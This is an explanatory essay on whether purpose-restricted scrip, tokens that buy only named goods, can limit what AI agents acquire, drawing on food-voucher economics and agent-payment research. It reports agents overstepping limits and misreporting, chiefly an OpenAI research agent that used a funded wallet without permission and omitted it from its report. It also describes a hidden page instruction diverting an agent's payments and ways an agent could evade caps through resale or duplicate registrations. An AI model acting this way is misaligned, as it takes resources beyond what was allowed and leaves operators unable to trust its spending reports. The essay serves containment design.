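# Purpose-restricted scrip for AI agents: can tokens that buy only named goods limit what an agent acquires?

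## Scrip, vouchers and the problem of an agent that can spend

Scrip is a token that its issuer honours only for specified goods or services. Examples include a food voucher and a coupon for an hour on a rented computer. By contrast, almost anyone will accept money for almost anything, so whoever receives it can choose what to buy. This difference has begun to matter for AI agents, which now make purchases on their own. An agent that holds scrip instead of money might be able to do its job but have little means of acquiring anything else.

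A scrip system has an issuer, a holder, a redeemer and a ledger. The issuer creates the tokens, names the goods they can buy (the eligible goods) and guarantees their redemption. The holder can spend the tokens, and the redeemer accepts them and delivers the eligible goods. The ledger records how many tokens each holder has and which tokens holders have spent. With food vouchers, a government agency is the issuer, a household is the holder and a grocer is the redeemer. A mining company that paid its workers in scrip for the company store was both issuer and redeemer, and workers who wanted cash often had to sell their scrip below face value.

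Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2015), in *An Equilibrium Analysis of Scrip Systems*, use the word more loosely, for currencies that non-governmental organisations issue. In their examples, company towns used scrip where government money was scarce, and Washington, DC used it to reduce robberies of bus drivers, presumably because a thief has less use for scrip than for cash. Their model assumes that nobody can convert scrip into real dollars and that holders value it only for what it buys inside the system. An operator who wants to contain an agent has to make those assumptions true.

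An alternative to scrip is to give the agent money and check the receipts. Prewitt and Weyl (2022), in *Plural Money, Socially-Provided Goods, and the Principal-Agent Problem*, consider the same choice for a company and its sales staff. The company can buy everyone the same equipment, but it will guess badly at what each person needs. It can give each person a budget, but then someone has to audit the spending, since staff could buy fancy socks instead of sales trips. Vouchers that work only in approved places would let staff choose without an audit. Prewitt and Weyl concede that earlier community currencies disappointed because people found it too easy and too tempting to exchange them for dollars. They expect programmable digital currencies to solve this with self-enforcing rules, but they offer no trial of the idea.

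### How an AI agent comes to spend

An AI agent is a language model joined to an ordinary computer program. According to *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, the program keeps the model running over time and on task. The model writes a request, such as a web search or a command to start a rented machine. The program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model writes the next request. When the service that receives a request charges a fee, the request is a purchase, and nothing in the cycle requires a person to review it first.

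A person usually approves a total and leaves the separate purchases to the agent. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the maker of a granola bar gives her agent $400 to build and run a social media campaign. The sum covers advertising on TikTok or Instagram as well as images, music and a script. *AI Agents Just Got Their Own Company Credit Cards* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the financial company Mercury has begun issuing cards to agents, which previously had to borrow a human's. The volume is already large. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on a single blockchain, Base. Many of the purchases Roberts expects are tiny, such as 27 cents for a piece of content, which is less than a human's attention costs.

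Computing time works in much the same way, although the agent need not handle any money. *RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment in which a research agent generates data, trains candidate AI models and evaluates them, all on a fixed budget. Each service checks the remaining budget before a call and records what the call used afterwards. When the budget runs out, the agent can do nothing more that would draw on it, and the system halts any training run in progress. The agent can check its balance at any time, so dividing the budget becomes part of the research problem.

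### A week and $1,000

Consider an agent that has one week to reproduce a published machine-learning experiment. Its operator gives it 600 compute tokens, 300 data tokens and $100 of unrestricted money. (Engineers also use "token" for the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes; here the word means a unit of scrip.)

Each compute token buys $1 of time on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips developers use to train most AI models. Only one named provider accepts the tokens, and it charges $2 an hour, so the 600 tokens buy 300 GPU-hours. That is enough to run one GPU for the whole week (168 hours) and a second for 132 hours. Each data token buys $1 of dataset licences from any of three named vendors. The $100 is for things the operator did not foresee.

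The operator is the issuer and keeps the ledger. The GPU provider and the three vendors are the redeemers, and the operator pays them in dollars for the tokens they accept. On paper, the agent can spend $1,000 in all, but only $100 of it freely. Unlike the agent in *RSIGym*, which can move a single balance between data and training as it sees fit, this agent cannot turn spare data tokens into GPU time, even if the experiment needs less data and more computing than the operator guessed.

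### What the operator wants to limit

An operator may care about how much the agent spends, what it buys, or what it can do with its purchases afterwards. A control that limits one of these can leave the others unrestricted.

The amount an agent can spend is the easiest thing to limit, and this does not require scrip, since a payment card with a $1,000 ceiling would hold the agent to the same total. The tokens also restrict the purpose of the spending, because $600 of the total can go only to one provider for one service. Other tools, such as signed mandates and narrowly scoped payment credentials, also aim to restrict purpose, but scrip builds the limit into what the agent holds.

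Neither kind of limit controls much beyond the purchase itself. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the case of a task that may spend twenty dollars on one isolated, read-only computer. The price is right, the order is valid and the provider delivers, so every check on the payment passes, but the machine comes with an administrator's credential and the power to act on outside networks. The problem is plainer still in the week-long example, because the provider sells GPU time without asking what it is for. The agent could use all 300 properly purchased hours for the experiment or use some of them to run a service for somebody else, and the ledger would show the same 600 tokens redeemed for the same eligible good.

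### Why an agent overspends

The reasons for bad spending differ as much as the limits do, and they put very different strain on a restriction.

The cause is often a loop. A training job fails, the agent restarts it, and it fails again for the same reason. Each attempt costs a few cents, but the bill can reach thousands of dollars before anyone notices. This pattern recurs in the 63 budget overruns that Khan (2026) collected in *Token Budgets*. Telling the agent to be thrifty is a weak remedy. *Agent Contracts* (2026) cites experiments in which language models often exceeded the limits researchers had set on the length of their reasoning, especially when those limits were tight. A balance enforced by an outside service works better, and even a crude one is enough here because an agent stuck in a loop isn't trying to get around it. In the example, the loss stops at 600 tokens, although the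 agent may have none left for the real experiment.

An agent can also fall into what Tomašev and colleagues call "agent traps", websites and other inputs designed to divert it from its instructions, for instance into paying for something its user never authorised. Suppose a page about a dataset carries a hidden instruction to send a $500 verification fee to an unknown account. The account's owner cannot redeem the tokens, so the agent can lose at most its $100. Scrip offers less protection if the page persuades the agent to spend all 300 data tokens on worthless licences from an approved vendor, because both the vendor and the goods are eligible.

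The hardest case is an agent that seeks resources on purpose. OpenAI disclosed an example in October 2026. Grigera Naón (2026) reports in *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* that one of the company's internal research models was updating a cryptocurrency trading app on June 26. The model had to pay fees on Sepolia, a test network for developers. It tried to get free test tokens, failed, and then used a funded wallet without permission. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission*, adds that the agent left the spending out of its report.

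This incident supports only limited conclusions. The model took the tokens to finish its assigned job, there is no sign that it was building up a reserve, and the tokens had little real-world value. Still, test tokens are close to scrip because they are meant to pay for transactions on a trial network. Their narrow use kept the loss small but did not stop the agent from taking another holder's tokens when its own ran short. The missing line in the report also shows why the ledger must be kept where the agent cannot edit it, and why an operator should not rely on the agent's own account of its spending.

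### From markets inside computers to currencies for agents

Computer scientists used scrip long before agents of this kind existed. Kash and colleagues trace the practice to the 1960s, when users at Harvard University used it to share out time on a PDP-1 computer. Miller and Drexler (1988) took the idea much further in *Markets and Computation*, proposing that programs should buy processor time, memory and services from one another. They called this arrangement "agoric", from the Greek word for a marketplace. In such a system, the owners of machine resources charge programs for using them, and those programs pass the cost on to whomever they serve, perhaps with a fee on top, until the bill reaches a human user.

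Part of their argument concerned programs that take more than their share. Round-robin scheduling, a common way to divide processor time, gives every running process an equal turn. One process among ten gets a tenth of the time, but if it starts nine copies of itself, it and its copies get ten turns out of nineteen, or about 53%. When processor time is owned and traded, copying brings no such advantage, because someone has to pay for each turn. A companion paper, Drexler and Miller's *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (1988), worked out auctions for processor time and negotiated payments for storage, under which programs that cannot pay their rent lose their place in memory.

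*Markets and Computation* also contains the best argument for expecting scrip to work better on software than it did on miners, which is that a computer system can make breaking a rule impossible, while a legal system can only penalise people who break it. This holds only where the system's foundations control everything an agent can do, and they don't when the agent rents machines and buys data from outside firms. Miller and Drexler also wanted resources to flow to their best use, rather than to confine anything. They expected a variety of local currencies with exchange rates between them, and hoped that an idle personal computer might earn its owner money by serving others.

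Markets of this sort remained mostly a research subject. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems* (Bredin, Kotz and Rus, 1999) argued for them in systems of mobile agents, which are programs that move from one computer to another. Several laboratories used scrip to share out experimental equipment, including a network of wireless sensors. Kash and colleagues note that the human users of one deployed system soon learned to split a single bid into several because the auction's method of choosing winners rewarded it. So even people who just wanted to get their work done looked for gaps in the rules.

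In a 2025 Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev and colleagues also considered separate currencies, but for a different reason. They fear that agents trading at machine speed could set off something like the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped cause a sudden collapse in share prices, and that the damage would spread to everyone else. They call a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another a "sandbox economy". They classify these economies by origin, meaning whether people build them deliberately or they emerge as agents spread, and by permeability, meaning how much events inside and outside the sandbox can affect each other. They argue that the present course leads to an accidental and highly permeable economy, which in practice means that agents will take part in the existing one.

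A currency made for agents would provide partial insulation. Tomašev and colleagues would still allow exchange with ordinary money, so that someone could buy a computing budget for an agent, but they would regulate the exchange and perhaps require some human oversight. They also raise the possibility of using several specialised currencies, so that trouble in one would not spread to the rest, and of tying some to shared computing resources. The compute tokens in the example are a small version of that last idea. They recommend pilot programmes because nobody has tested the proposal yet.

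For a single agent's tokens, permeability can be usefully defined more narrowly as how easily value passes between the closed token economy and the ordinary one. It cannot be zero. Tomašev and colleagues say that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless, and in this example the GPU provider has electricity bills to pay and will not accept tokens that it can never turn into dollars. The operator therefore has to let redeemers exchange tokens for dollars but not let the agent do so. Tomašev and colleagues also describe permeability as a collective property that no single actor controls, which is true even for one agent's tokens. The operator can refuse to give the agent dollars for its tokens, but it cannot control whether a stranger offers the agent money for the GPU time that the tokens buy.

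## When a restriction on purpose limits spending and when it does not

Economists have long studied restricted purchasing power, mostly because governments give food aid in that form. *The Economics of Public Measures to Subsidize Food Consumption* (Southworth, 1945) compares vouchers with cash using a model that economists still use, and *SNAP and Food Consumption* (Hoynes, McGranahan and Schanzenbach, 2015) gives a modern version. The model's main result is that, for many holders, a voucher has exactly the same effect as cash, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to contain an agent with scrip.

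### What the holder can afford

Suppose a holder has an amount M of unrestricted money and scrip with a face value of S. The scrip buys only one good, which costs p per unit. The holder buys x units of it and spends y dollars on everything else. Two limits apply:

p·x + y ≤ M + S

y ≤ M

The first limit is the holder's total purchasing power. The second exists because only money can buy goods the scrip doesn't cover. A holder who received M + S entirely in cash would face only the first limit.

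On a graph with the eligible good on the horizontal axis and other spending on the vertical axis, the cash holder's budget line is straight and slopes down from M + S. The scrip holder's line starts at M, stays flat until the holder has used all the scrip, then follows the cash line. The restriction removes every combination with more than M of other spending, which is the triangle above the flat stretch.

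A holder who would have spent at least S on the good if given cash has no reason to choose differently with scrip. That choice leaves at most M for other things, so it is still available with scrip, and scrip offers no combination that cash does not. Economists call this holder inframarginal. A constrained holder would have spent less than S on the good if given cash. With scrip, this holder typically ends up at the bend in the line, spending S on the good and M on everything else.

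In the week-long example, an agent with $1,000 in cash might choose to spend $620 on GPU time, $310 on data and $70 on other things. Giving it 600 compute tokens, 300 data tokens and $100 in cash instead would not change what it buys. With the same mix of tokens and cash, an agent that wanted to spend $500 on other things could spend only $100 on them.

Welfare economists count the second case as a loss because the holder would have preferred cash, but the operator issues the tokens to bring it about. An agent that wants as much unrestricted spending as it can get is always constrained. The ceiling y ≤ M holds whatever the agent wants, provided that the agent cannot sell its tokens and that M includes all of its money.

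### Selling tokens raises the ceiling

Let r be the leakage rate, the unrestricted value that a holder can extract from one unit of scrip as a fraction of its face value. If the agent sells tokens with a face value of z, it receives r·z in money. It cannot sell more than S, so the ceiling on other spending becomes:

y ≤ M + rS

The flat stretch of the budget line now slopes downward. For each extra dollar of other spending, the agent gives up 1/r dollars' worth of eligible goods, or about $1.67 when r is 0.6.

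Suppose an agent has $100 in money and 900 tokens, each of which it can sell for r dollars. The ceiling on its spending outside the named goods is $100 at r = 0 and 100 + 0.6 × 900, or $640, at r = 0.6. At r = 1 the ceiling is $1,000, and the tokens are equivalent to money. The two kinds of token may also sell at different rates. If the agent can sell its 600 compute tokens at 0.6 but cannot sell its data tokens, the ceiling is $460.

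To reach $640, the agent has to sell every token and abandon the experiment. If it instead uses 700 tokens on its assigned work and sells the other 200, it has only $220 to spend freely, but the operator may not notice the sale because the agent still has results to show.

By the same formula, an operator who can tolerate at most $200 of free spending needs r to stay below (200 − 100)/900, or about 0.11. Doubling the number of tokens would halve that limit. The operator can influence r but cannot set it directly, because it depends on the resale market, including how hard buyers are to find and what they risk.

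### Tokens can free the agent's own cash

Even at r = 0, tokens can leave an agent with more money to spend freely. Value is fungible, meaning one unit can replace another, so a gift for one purpose frees money for others.

Suppose the agent has $500 left from an earlier job, in an account that the operator does not control. With the operator's $100, it has $600 in cash, and it plans to spend $400 of that on GPU time and keep $200 for other things. If it then receives 600 compute tokens, it can pay for the same GPU time with 400 of them and keep all $600. The amount it can spend on other things rises by $400 without the agent selling anything, and the ledger records only purchases of an eligible good.

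In general, the cash released equals the smaller of the tokens' value and the amount of its own cash the agent would otherwise have spent on the good. Each token that replaces a planned purchase therefore releases its full face value, which is more than the agent would get by selling it. If the agent in this example also sold its 200 spare compute tokens at r = 0.6, it would have $720 to spend freely. If it sold all 600 and paid for its GPU time in cash, it would have only $560.

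Other spending still cannot exceed the ceiling M, but M is now $600 because it includes all the money the agent can reach, not just what this operator supplied. Scrip is therefore a tight limit for an agent that has almost no other money, but a weak one for an agent with its own income.

### What food-stamp recipients did

People do not always behave as the model predicts. In the late 1980s the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) authorised trials that replaced food stamps, which were paper coupons at the time, with checks that recipients could spend on anything. Fraker, Martini and Ohls (1995), in *The Effect of Food Stamp Cashout on Food Expenditures*, compared four of these "cash-out" trials. Two assigned households to checks or coupons at random. The other two compared whole counties and changed other welfare rules at the same time, which makes their results harder to interpret.

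| Demonstration | Design | Food spending with checks, relative to coupons | Fall per dollar of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | Random; about 600 households in each group | −6.9% | 18 cents |
| Alabama "pure" cash-out | Random; about 1,200 households in each group | −0.3% (not significant) | None |
| Washington State | Five matched pairs of counties; about 800 households in all | −15.7% | 21 cents |
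| Alabama ASSETS | Three matched pairs of counties; about 1,400 households in all | −21.9% | 28 cents |

Under Southworth's model, a switch from coupons to cash should affect only the households that coupons constrain. In the randomised Alabama trial, 25% of coupon households reported spending less on food than their benefit, compared with 10% in San Diego. Food spending should therefore have fallen more in Alabama than in San Diego, but it did not fall in Alabama at all.

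Fraker and colleagues think how the money was paid, and for how long, explains this. The randomised Alabama trial lasted only eight months and sent the food money as a separate check. Elsewhere, households that also received cash welfare got one check for both, and most San Diego recipients of a combined check could not say roughly how much of it was for food. If they are right, Alabama families kept buying the same food, though no rule required it, because they still saw the money as food money.

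Whitmore (2002), in *What Are Food Stamps Worth?*, used data from experiments in two states and reached a conclusion closer to Southworth's. Inframarginal recipients did not change their behaviour when they got cash. Whitmore estimates that 20% to 30% of recipients were constrained, and that these recipients valued their benefits at 80% of face value on average. In Whitmore's survey evidence, stamps sold on the street for about 65% of face value. At that rate, the ceiling in the running example would be $685.

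Autor (2004), in *The Expenditure Function*, a set of teaching notes on Whitmore's study, reports that constrained households valued an additional dollar of stamps at 72 to 95 cents. That is more than the street price, so many of them had no reason to sell. An agent may be more willing to sell. A family can usually find some use for more food, but an agent that has finished its experiment may have no use for the remaining GPU time, and would then gain by selling it at almost any price.

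The San Diego data also support an explanation based on who controls a household's money rather than how people think about money. USDA Economic Research Service's *Explaining the Food Stamp Cash-Out Puzzle* finds that food spending differs between checks and coupons only in households with more than one adult. In those households, a check may give more cash to a member who would rather spend it on something other than food.

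The best evidence against fungibility comes from shop records. *How Are SNAP Benefits Spent?* (Hastings and Shapiro, 2018) followed nearly half a million regular customers of one American grocery chain from 2006 to 2012. SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, replaced food stamps and pays benefits onto an electronic card. Hastings and Shapiro estimated its effect from households' spending before and after joining, the timing of their exit from the programme, and benefit increases that Congress made in 2008 and 2009.

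Each dollar of benefits raised food spending by 50 to 60 cents under all three methods. An extra dollar of cash raised it by no more than 10 cents. Hastings and Shapiro obtained the cash estimate from swings in the price of petrol, which changed how much money households had for everything else but hardly changed what they spent on food. The gap remained even among households that had already been spending more on food than they received in benefits, for whom the model predicts no gap. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that households treated the benefits as fungible with other income.

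Hastings and Shapiro attribute the gap to mental accounting, the habit of treating money differently according to its source or label. Two other findings fit this explanation. Visitors to a food pantry often said they would use extra benefits and extra cash for different things. Households on SNAP also put less effort into saving money with coupons and store brands, but only on items that SNAP covered.

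Extra SNAP benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic had a similar effect. Digital Government Hub's *How Were Extra SNAP Benefits Spent?* summarises an analysis of household panel data. Recipients spent about $150 more a month on food at home, or roughly 50 cents for each extra dollar of benefits, and there was little sign that they spent more on other goods.

This effect does not always occur. Hastings and Shapiro cite a study of the county-by-county introduction of food stamps, which estimated that each benefit dollar raised food spending by 16 to 32 cents and could not rule out that cash had the same effect. Vouchers that cover more goods can also work much like cash. According to *Spending Behavior and Economic Impacts of Urban Digital Consumption Vouchers* (2025), Taiwan's 2008 vouchers produced only about 24 cents of new consumption per dollar, because most people used them for purchases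 they had already planned.

### Why a safety limit should not rely on mental accounting

Even in Hastings and Shapiro's data, vouchers restrict spending only partly, though more than theory predicts. If a dollar of benefits adds 50 to 60 cents to food spending, the household spends 40 to 50 cents less of its own money on food. A token that freed the same share of an agent's cash would give it nearly as much to spend on other goods as a token it could sell at r = 0.6.

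These figures are also averages, which suit a food programme because it succeeds if most families eat better. But an operator has to worry about the one agent that behaves unusually, and can learn little about it from an average.

A small gain is also enough to override mental accounting. Hastings and Shapiro model it as a psychological penalty for departing from a usual level of food spending. In the fitted model, a household would give up 0.84% of a month's consumption to avoid the penalty for a $100 departure. For a household that consumes $2,000 a month, that is about $17. If the household would gain more than that by spending the $100 differently, it would do so.

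The ceiling y ≤ M + rS follows from what the redeemers accept and what the tokens sell for, so it applies equally to an agent that lacks this habit and treats every dollar alike.

### Do language models treat earmarked money as fungible?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that gives a working agent both restricted tokens and cash of its own, and then measures how much cash the tokens release. Recent tests of agents' spending use a single pool of money. In *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026), simulated sellers all draw on one wallet. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment on coding agents, but what it varies is whether a cap exists and whether the agent knows about it. (The tokens in that cap are fragments of text.)

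Researchers have tested language models for mental accounting with written questions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts a well-known problem about a theatre ticket. In the original, people who have lost a ticket are less willing to buy another than people who have lost cash equal to its price are to buy their first. The adapted test replaces the ticket with an investment and checks whether the model's answer changes in the same way.

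*Do LLMs Keep Mental Accounts?* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the question, covering both nonfungibility and sunk costs. A sunk-cost effect is a tendency to continue with a project because of what one has already spent on it. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sunk-cost effects Chen and colleagues found varied in strength, and even in direction, with the model and the conditions.

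Other results on the sunk-cost effect also conflict. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found the effect in six Claude and GPT models, ranging from 3.6 points in GPT-5.6 Luna to 15 points in Claude Opus 5. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found essentially none in the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B under any wording or persona tested. Imperatrice and colleagues' own test shows that the choice of measure can matter. The decision model Jev never chose to invest in 2,000 trials, yet mentioning earlier spending raised the probability it assigned to investing by five to nine percentage points. None of these results measures fungibility directly, but they give an operator little reason to expect a particular habit from a given model.

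Labels affect models, but not dependably. The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) were mostly consistent, but they weighted identical portfolios differently when the experimenters changed the labels or the order. In *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), 37.5% of the ChatGPT and Qwen agents copied a human preference for one currency over another when doing so cost nothing, and the tendency weakened as the cost rose. This is more worrying for anyone who would rely on a label, because such a habit would be weakest when the agent had most to gain from moving money.

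Instructions can shift these habits too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested models released between 2022 and 2024 and found that telling a model to think as a rational investor made its answers modestly less human-like. Training may have a larger effect. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compared 20 models and found that, unlike conversational models, those built for reasoning came closer to rational choice and were unaffected by whether a question was framed in terms of gains or losses. The comparison suggests that training in mathematical reasoning is a key cause. If that carries over to earmarked money, the models best suited to long, complicated jobs may also be the most likely to treat tokens and cash as interchangeable.

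However, in *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on tasks with limited budgets, all three models tested on 72 tasks that needed only cheap evidence still spent more as their budgets grew. An agent that behaves this way might use extra compute tokens to run more experiments, which would waste GPU time but free up less cash.

Researchers could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by giving two groups of agents the same job and the same cash, then giving one group another $600 in cash and the other 600 compute tokens. Fungibility predicts that agents that would buy more than $600 of GPU time either way will buy the same amount in both groups. A second version should give the agents something else to buy, because otherwise they have no reason to save their cash.

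## Issuing tokens: quantity, price, expiry and hoarding

The ceiling on an agent's free spending, M + rS, rises with S, the face value of its tokens. The issuer can limit S, but the best way to do so depends on what happens to a token after the agent spends it. With a voucher, the operator issues it, the agent spends it once, the redeemer exchanges it for dollars, and the operator cancels it. Circulating scrip stays in use, because whoever earns a token by working can spend it on someone else's work. The compute tokens in the week-long example are vouchers. Agents that hire one another would need circulating scrip.

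### How many vouchers an agent can save up

Suppose the job becomes permanent and the operator issues 600 compute tokens every week. If the tokens never expire, an agent that saves them all for a year has 31,200, enough for 15,600 GPU-hours. It could then ask for all that computing at once, although the operator meant it to use about 300 hours a week.

Expiry dates limit this. If the operator issues g tokens a week and each lasts T weeks, every valid token dates from the last T weeks. The agent's balance therefore cannot exceed what the operator issued in that time:

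S ≤ g·T

With 600 tokens a week and a four-week life, the agent can hold at most 2,400 tokens, or briefly 3,000 if the operator adds a fifth batch just before the first expires. At $2 per GPU-hour, 2,400 tokens buy 1,200 GPU-hours, enough to run 1,200 GPUs for an hour or seven GPUs for a week. Without that overlap, this is the most the agent can demand from the provider at once, as long as it cannot collect tokens from other holders.

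The bound applies to the tokens an agent holds at one moment. Over a period of w weeks, the agent can redeem up to g·(T + w), because new tokens arrive while it spends the old ones. An agent that starts a week with a full balance could redeem 3,000 tokens that week. Expiry does not reduce the long-run total redeemed by an agent that spends its 600 tokens every week.

An agent that saves its tokens can gain more by selling them. With $100 in money and a resale rate of 0.6, an agent could end up with at most $460 by selling one week's compute tokens, or $1,540 by selling four weeks' worth.

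A shorter token life lowers these figures but leaves less room for work that needs more tokens at some times than others. With a two-week life, the agent could never save enough for a training run that needs 900 GPU-hours at once. Expiry also encourages waste, because an agent with no use for tokens that are about to expire loses nothing by running a pointless experiment or selling them for whatever it can get.

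An operator can hand out tokens well in advance without raising the ceiling if each batch has a start date as well as an expiry date. The US food programme WIC (the Special Supplemental Nutrition Program for Women, Infants, and Children) has used a version of this. Meckel (2020), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, reports that Texas clinics used to give families three months' worth of paper vouchers at a time, each usable for only 30 days.

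All of this assumes that the operator knows how many agents it is dealing with. An agent registered under ten names can collect ten grants, which raises its ceiling from 2,400 tokens to 24,000. Friedman, Halpern and Kash (2006), in *Efficiency and Nash Equilibria in a Scrip System for P2P Networks*, warn that any system that gives newcomers money encourages such duplicates. They describe a similar trick on the file-sharing network Kazaa, which gave each new user an average reputation. Users took files without sharing any until their reputation fell, then deleted their stored information and rejoined as new users.

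Friedman and colleagues would let newcomers join with no money and earn their first tokens by working. That cannot help with vouchers, because nobody earns them. The operator has to tie each grant to something an agent cannot duplicate, such as a job that the operator itself assigned. (An agent that splits one grant among sub-agents does not raise the total.)

### Tokens for a dollar or tokens for an hour

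The operator could issue 300 tokens that each buy one GPU-hour instead of 600 tokens that each buy a dollar's worth. At $2 an hour the two are equivalent. They differ as soon as the price changes:

| Price of a GPU-hour | 600 one-dollar tokens | 300 one-hour tokens |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 600 hours for $600 | 300 hours for $300 |
| $2 | 300 hours for $600 | 300 hours for $600 |
| $4 | 150 hours for $600 | 300 hours for $1,200 |

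A token denominated in dollars limits the operator's bill, but if prices halved, the agent could buy twice as much computing without anyone having decided to allow it. Tokens denominated in hours of chip time limit the computing itself, so they look safer for an operator who worries about what an agent could do with a great deal of it. They would also have to name the type of chip, because an hour on a newer one usually buys more computation.

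The drawback of quantity tokens is that the holder stops caring about price, which lets some sellers overcharge. This happened in WIC, a programme that gives low-income families fixed quantities of food and serves about half of all American infants. In the years Meckel studied, a pregnant woman in Texas normally got 5.5 gallons of milk, two dozen eggs and two pounds of cheese a month, among other things. She got the same food whatever the store charged, so she had no reason to look for a cheaper store. The cashier wrote the prices on the voucher by hand, and the store sent it to the state for payment. Because the voucher never went through the till, the store could charge the state more than it charged other customers. Programme rules forbade this, but according to EconoFact, a website that summarises economic research, Meckel found that small single-outlet grocers in Texas charged up to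 50% more.

Texas later replaced the paper with a card that stores process through the till. The state could then see a store's ordinary prices, and the store had to charge everyone the same. Counties switched at different times, so Meckel could separate the card's effect from other changes. The number of independent stores in the programme fell by 10.7%, and those that stayed raised their prices for WIC foods by 6.4% for other customers. Participation among pregnant women fell by 5.2%. Chain stores, which were less likely to have overcharged, hardly changed. Meckel estimates that the reform did more harm than good if each extra dollar of benefits that reaches a family is worth more than about 33 to 41 cents to society. Outside estimates put that value at $5.82 or more. She suggests keeping the card but subsidising stores in areas with few of them.

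California used a blunter method in 2012, when it stopped accepting new vendors for two years and cut what it paid small ones (Meckel, Rossin-Slater and Uniat, 2023, *Efficiency versus Equity in the Provision of In-Kind Benefits*). By the end of 2015 the number of small vendors had fallen by 55%, from 1,904 to 851. Average monthly food costs per participant fell by a third, from $63.47 to $42.37, though this is a simple before-and-after comparison and other factors may have contributed. The reform also reduced access. Having a small vendor nearby raised participation among first-time mothers by 1.4 percentage points, even though most mothers also had a large store in the area.

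How a seller behaves depends largely on its other customers. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2004), a research group in Washington, explains that an ordinary supermarket has to keep its prices low enough to attract people who pay with their own money, while a store that serves only WIC families does not. In 2018, according to the USDA Economic Research Service, stores that made more than half of their food sales through WIC were 2.2% of WIC stores but took in 10.6% of the programme's spending. States set a maximum price for each food, but Meckel cites research showing that prices at WIC-only stores closely follow that maximum. However, GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, could not tell whether prices were higher at WIC-only stores. It found that vouchers were worth more there on average, but it had no data on individual foods.

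In the week-long example, quantity tokens would be reasonable for GPU time because there is one provider and the operator can agree a price beforehand. They would be a poor choice for data, because a token good for "one dataset licence" would give the agent no reason to choose the cheapest of the three vendors. A vendor that sold mainly to token holders would, like a WIC-only store, have little reason to keep its prices down. Dollar tokens give the agent a reason to compare prices, but only while it is short of them. An agent with 200 data tokens that expire tomorrow and nothing else to buy has as little reason to look for a bargain as a WIC customer.

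### Scrip that agents earn from one another

With circulating scrip, the number of tokens affects whether anyone is willing to work. The standard example, retold in *Optimizing Scrip Systems* (Kash, Friedman and Halpern, 2012), is the Capitol Hill Baby Sitting Co-op, a group of parents in Washington, DC, who looked after one another's children. The co-op issued coupons, each worth half an hour of babysitting. At one point many couples wanted to save coupons for a later evening out, so they stayed in and looked for chances to babysit. But a couple could earn coupons only when another couple went out, so saving became harder as more couples tried to do it.

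The co-op tried several remedies, including a rule that members must go out a certain number of times, and none worked. Then it issued more coupons. Couples with a comfortable reserve went out again, which gave others the chance to earn. But the co-op kept issuing coupons until most couples had all they needed for the foreseeable future. Nobody wanted to babysit for more, so couples who wanted to go out could not find a sitter.

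Kash and colleagues turn this into a model. In each round, one randomly chosen agent wants a service. Some of the others can provide it, and each of these decides whether to volunteer. If any do, one randomly chosen volunteer does the work and the requester pays it one dollar of scrip. The requester gains a benefit γ and the provider loses a smaller amount α. An agent with no dollar cannot buy anything, and all agents value a benefit now more than the same benefit later.

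The only reason to earn a dollar is to avoid running out. An agent that already has plenty will not need another for a long time, and a benefit that far off is not worth working for today. Kash and colleagues show that an agent therefore does close to the best it can by following a threshold strategy, in which it volunteers only when it has fewer than k dollars. The agent finds its threshold by comparing α with γ, after discounting γ for the time its savings would last. If there are enough agents and they are patient enough, an equilibrium exists in which everyone follows a threshold strategy. Another equilibrium always exists in which nobody works, because there is no point in earning scrip that nobody will accept.

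Each completed request adds γ − α to the total welfare. In a large system almost every request finds a volunteer, so the main reason a request fails is that the requester has no money. If z is the share of agents with no money, the average gain per round is:

(1 − z)(γ − α)

When all agents are alike and stop working once they hold k dollars, the share holding i dollars is proportional to λ^i, for i from 0 to k, where λ is the number that gives the right average balance. If k is four and the average balance is two dollars, agents are spread evenly over the five balances from zero to four. A fifth of them have nothing, so a fifth of requests fail. If the average rises to three dollars, only about 5% have nothing. At an average of four dollars, everyone has reached the threshold, so nobody volunteers and all requests fail.

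Kash and colleagues call this a monetary crash. It comes sooner than the simple example suggests, because agents lower their thresholds as the amount of money grows. The system works best when the average balance is just below a critical level, but it stops just above that level, and adding more money does not restart it. Because the effect depends on the amount of money per agent, the total should grow with the population. The critical level depends on preferences that the designer can only estimate, so Kash and colleagues advise staying somewhat below it. The designer can also adjust the price of a service, since doubling the price has the same effect as halving everyone's balance. Kash and colleagues also cite later work showing that choosing volunteers who have little money can raise welfare.

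If other agents redeem the tokens, issuing too many brings work to a halt, because those agents are free to refuse them. Such a crash is fairly harmless for an operator who wants to contain agents. But if an outside GPU provider has agreed to honour every token, issuing too many lets agents acquire too much computing.

### Letting prices move

The crash depends on the fixed price of one dollar. If prices could move, Kash and colleagues expect that extra money would cause inflation instead. They expect that moving prices would also bring speculation, booms and busts, and the work of haggling over every transaction.

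Some evidence suggests that AI agents would handle moving prices badly. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic experiments on double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both make offers and trade when the offers meet. Human traders usually approach the price that balances supply and demand, but markets of language models approached it more slowly or not at all, so they allocated goods less efficiently.

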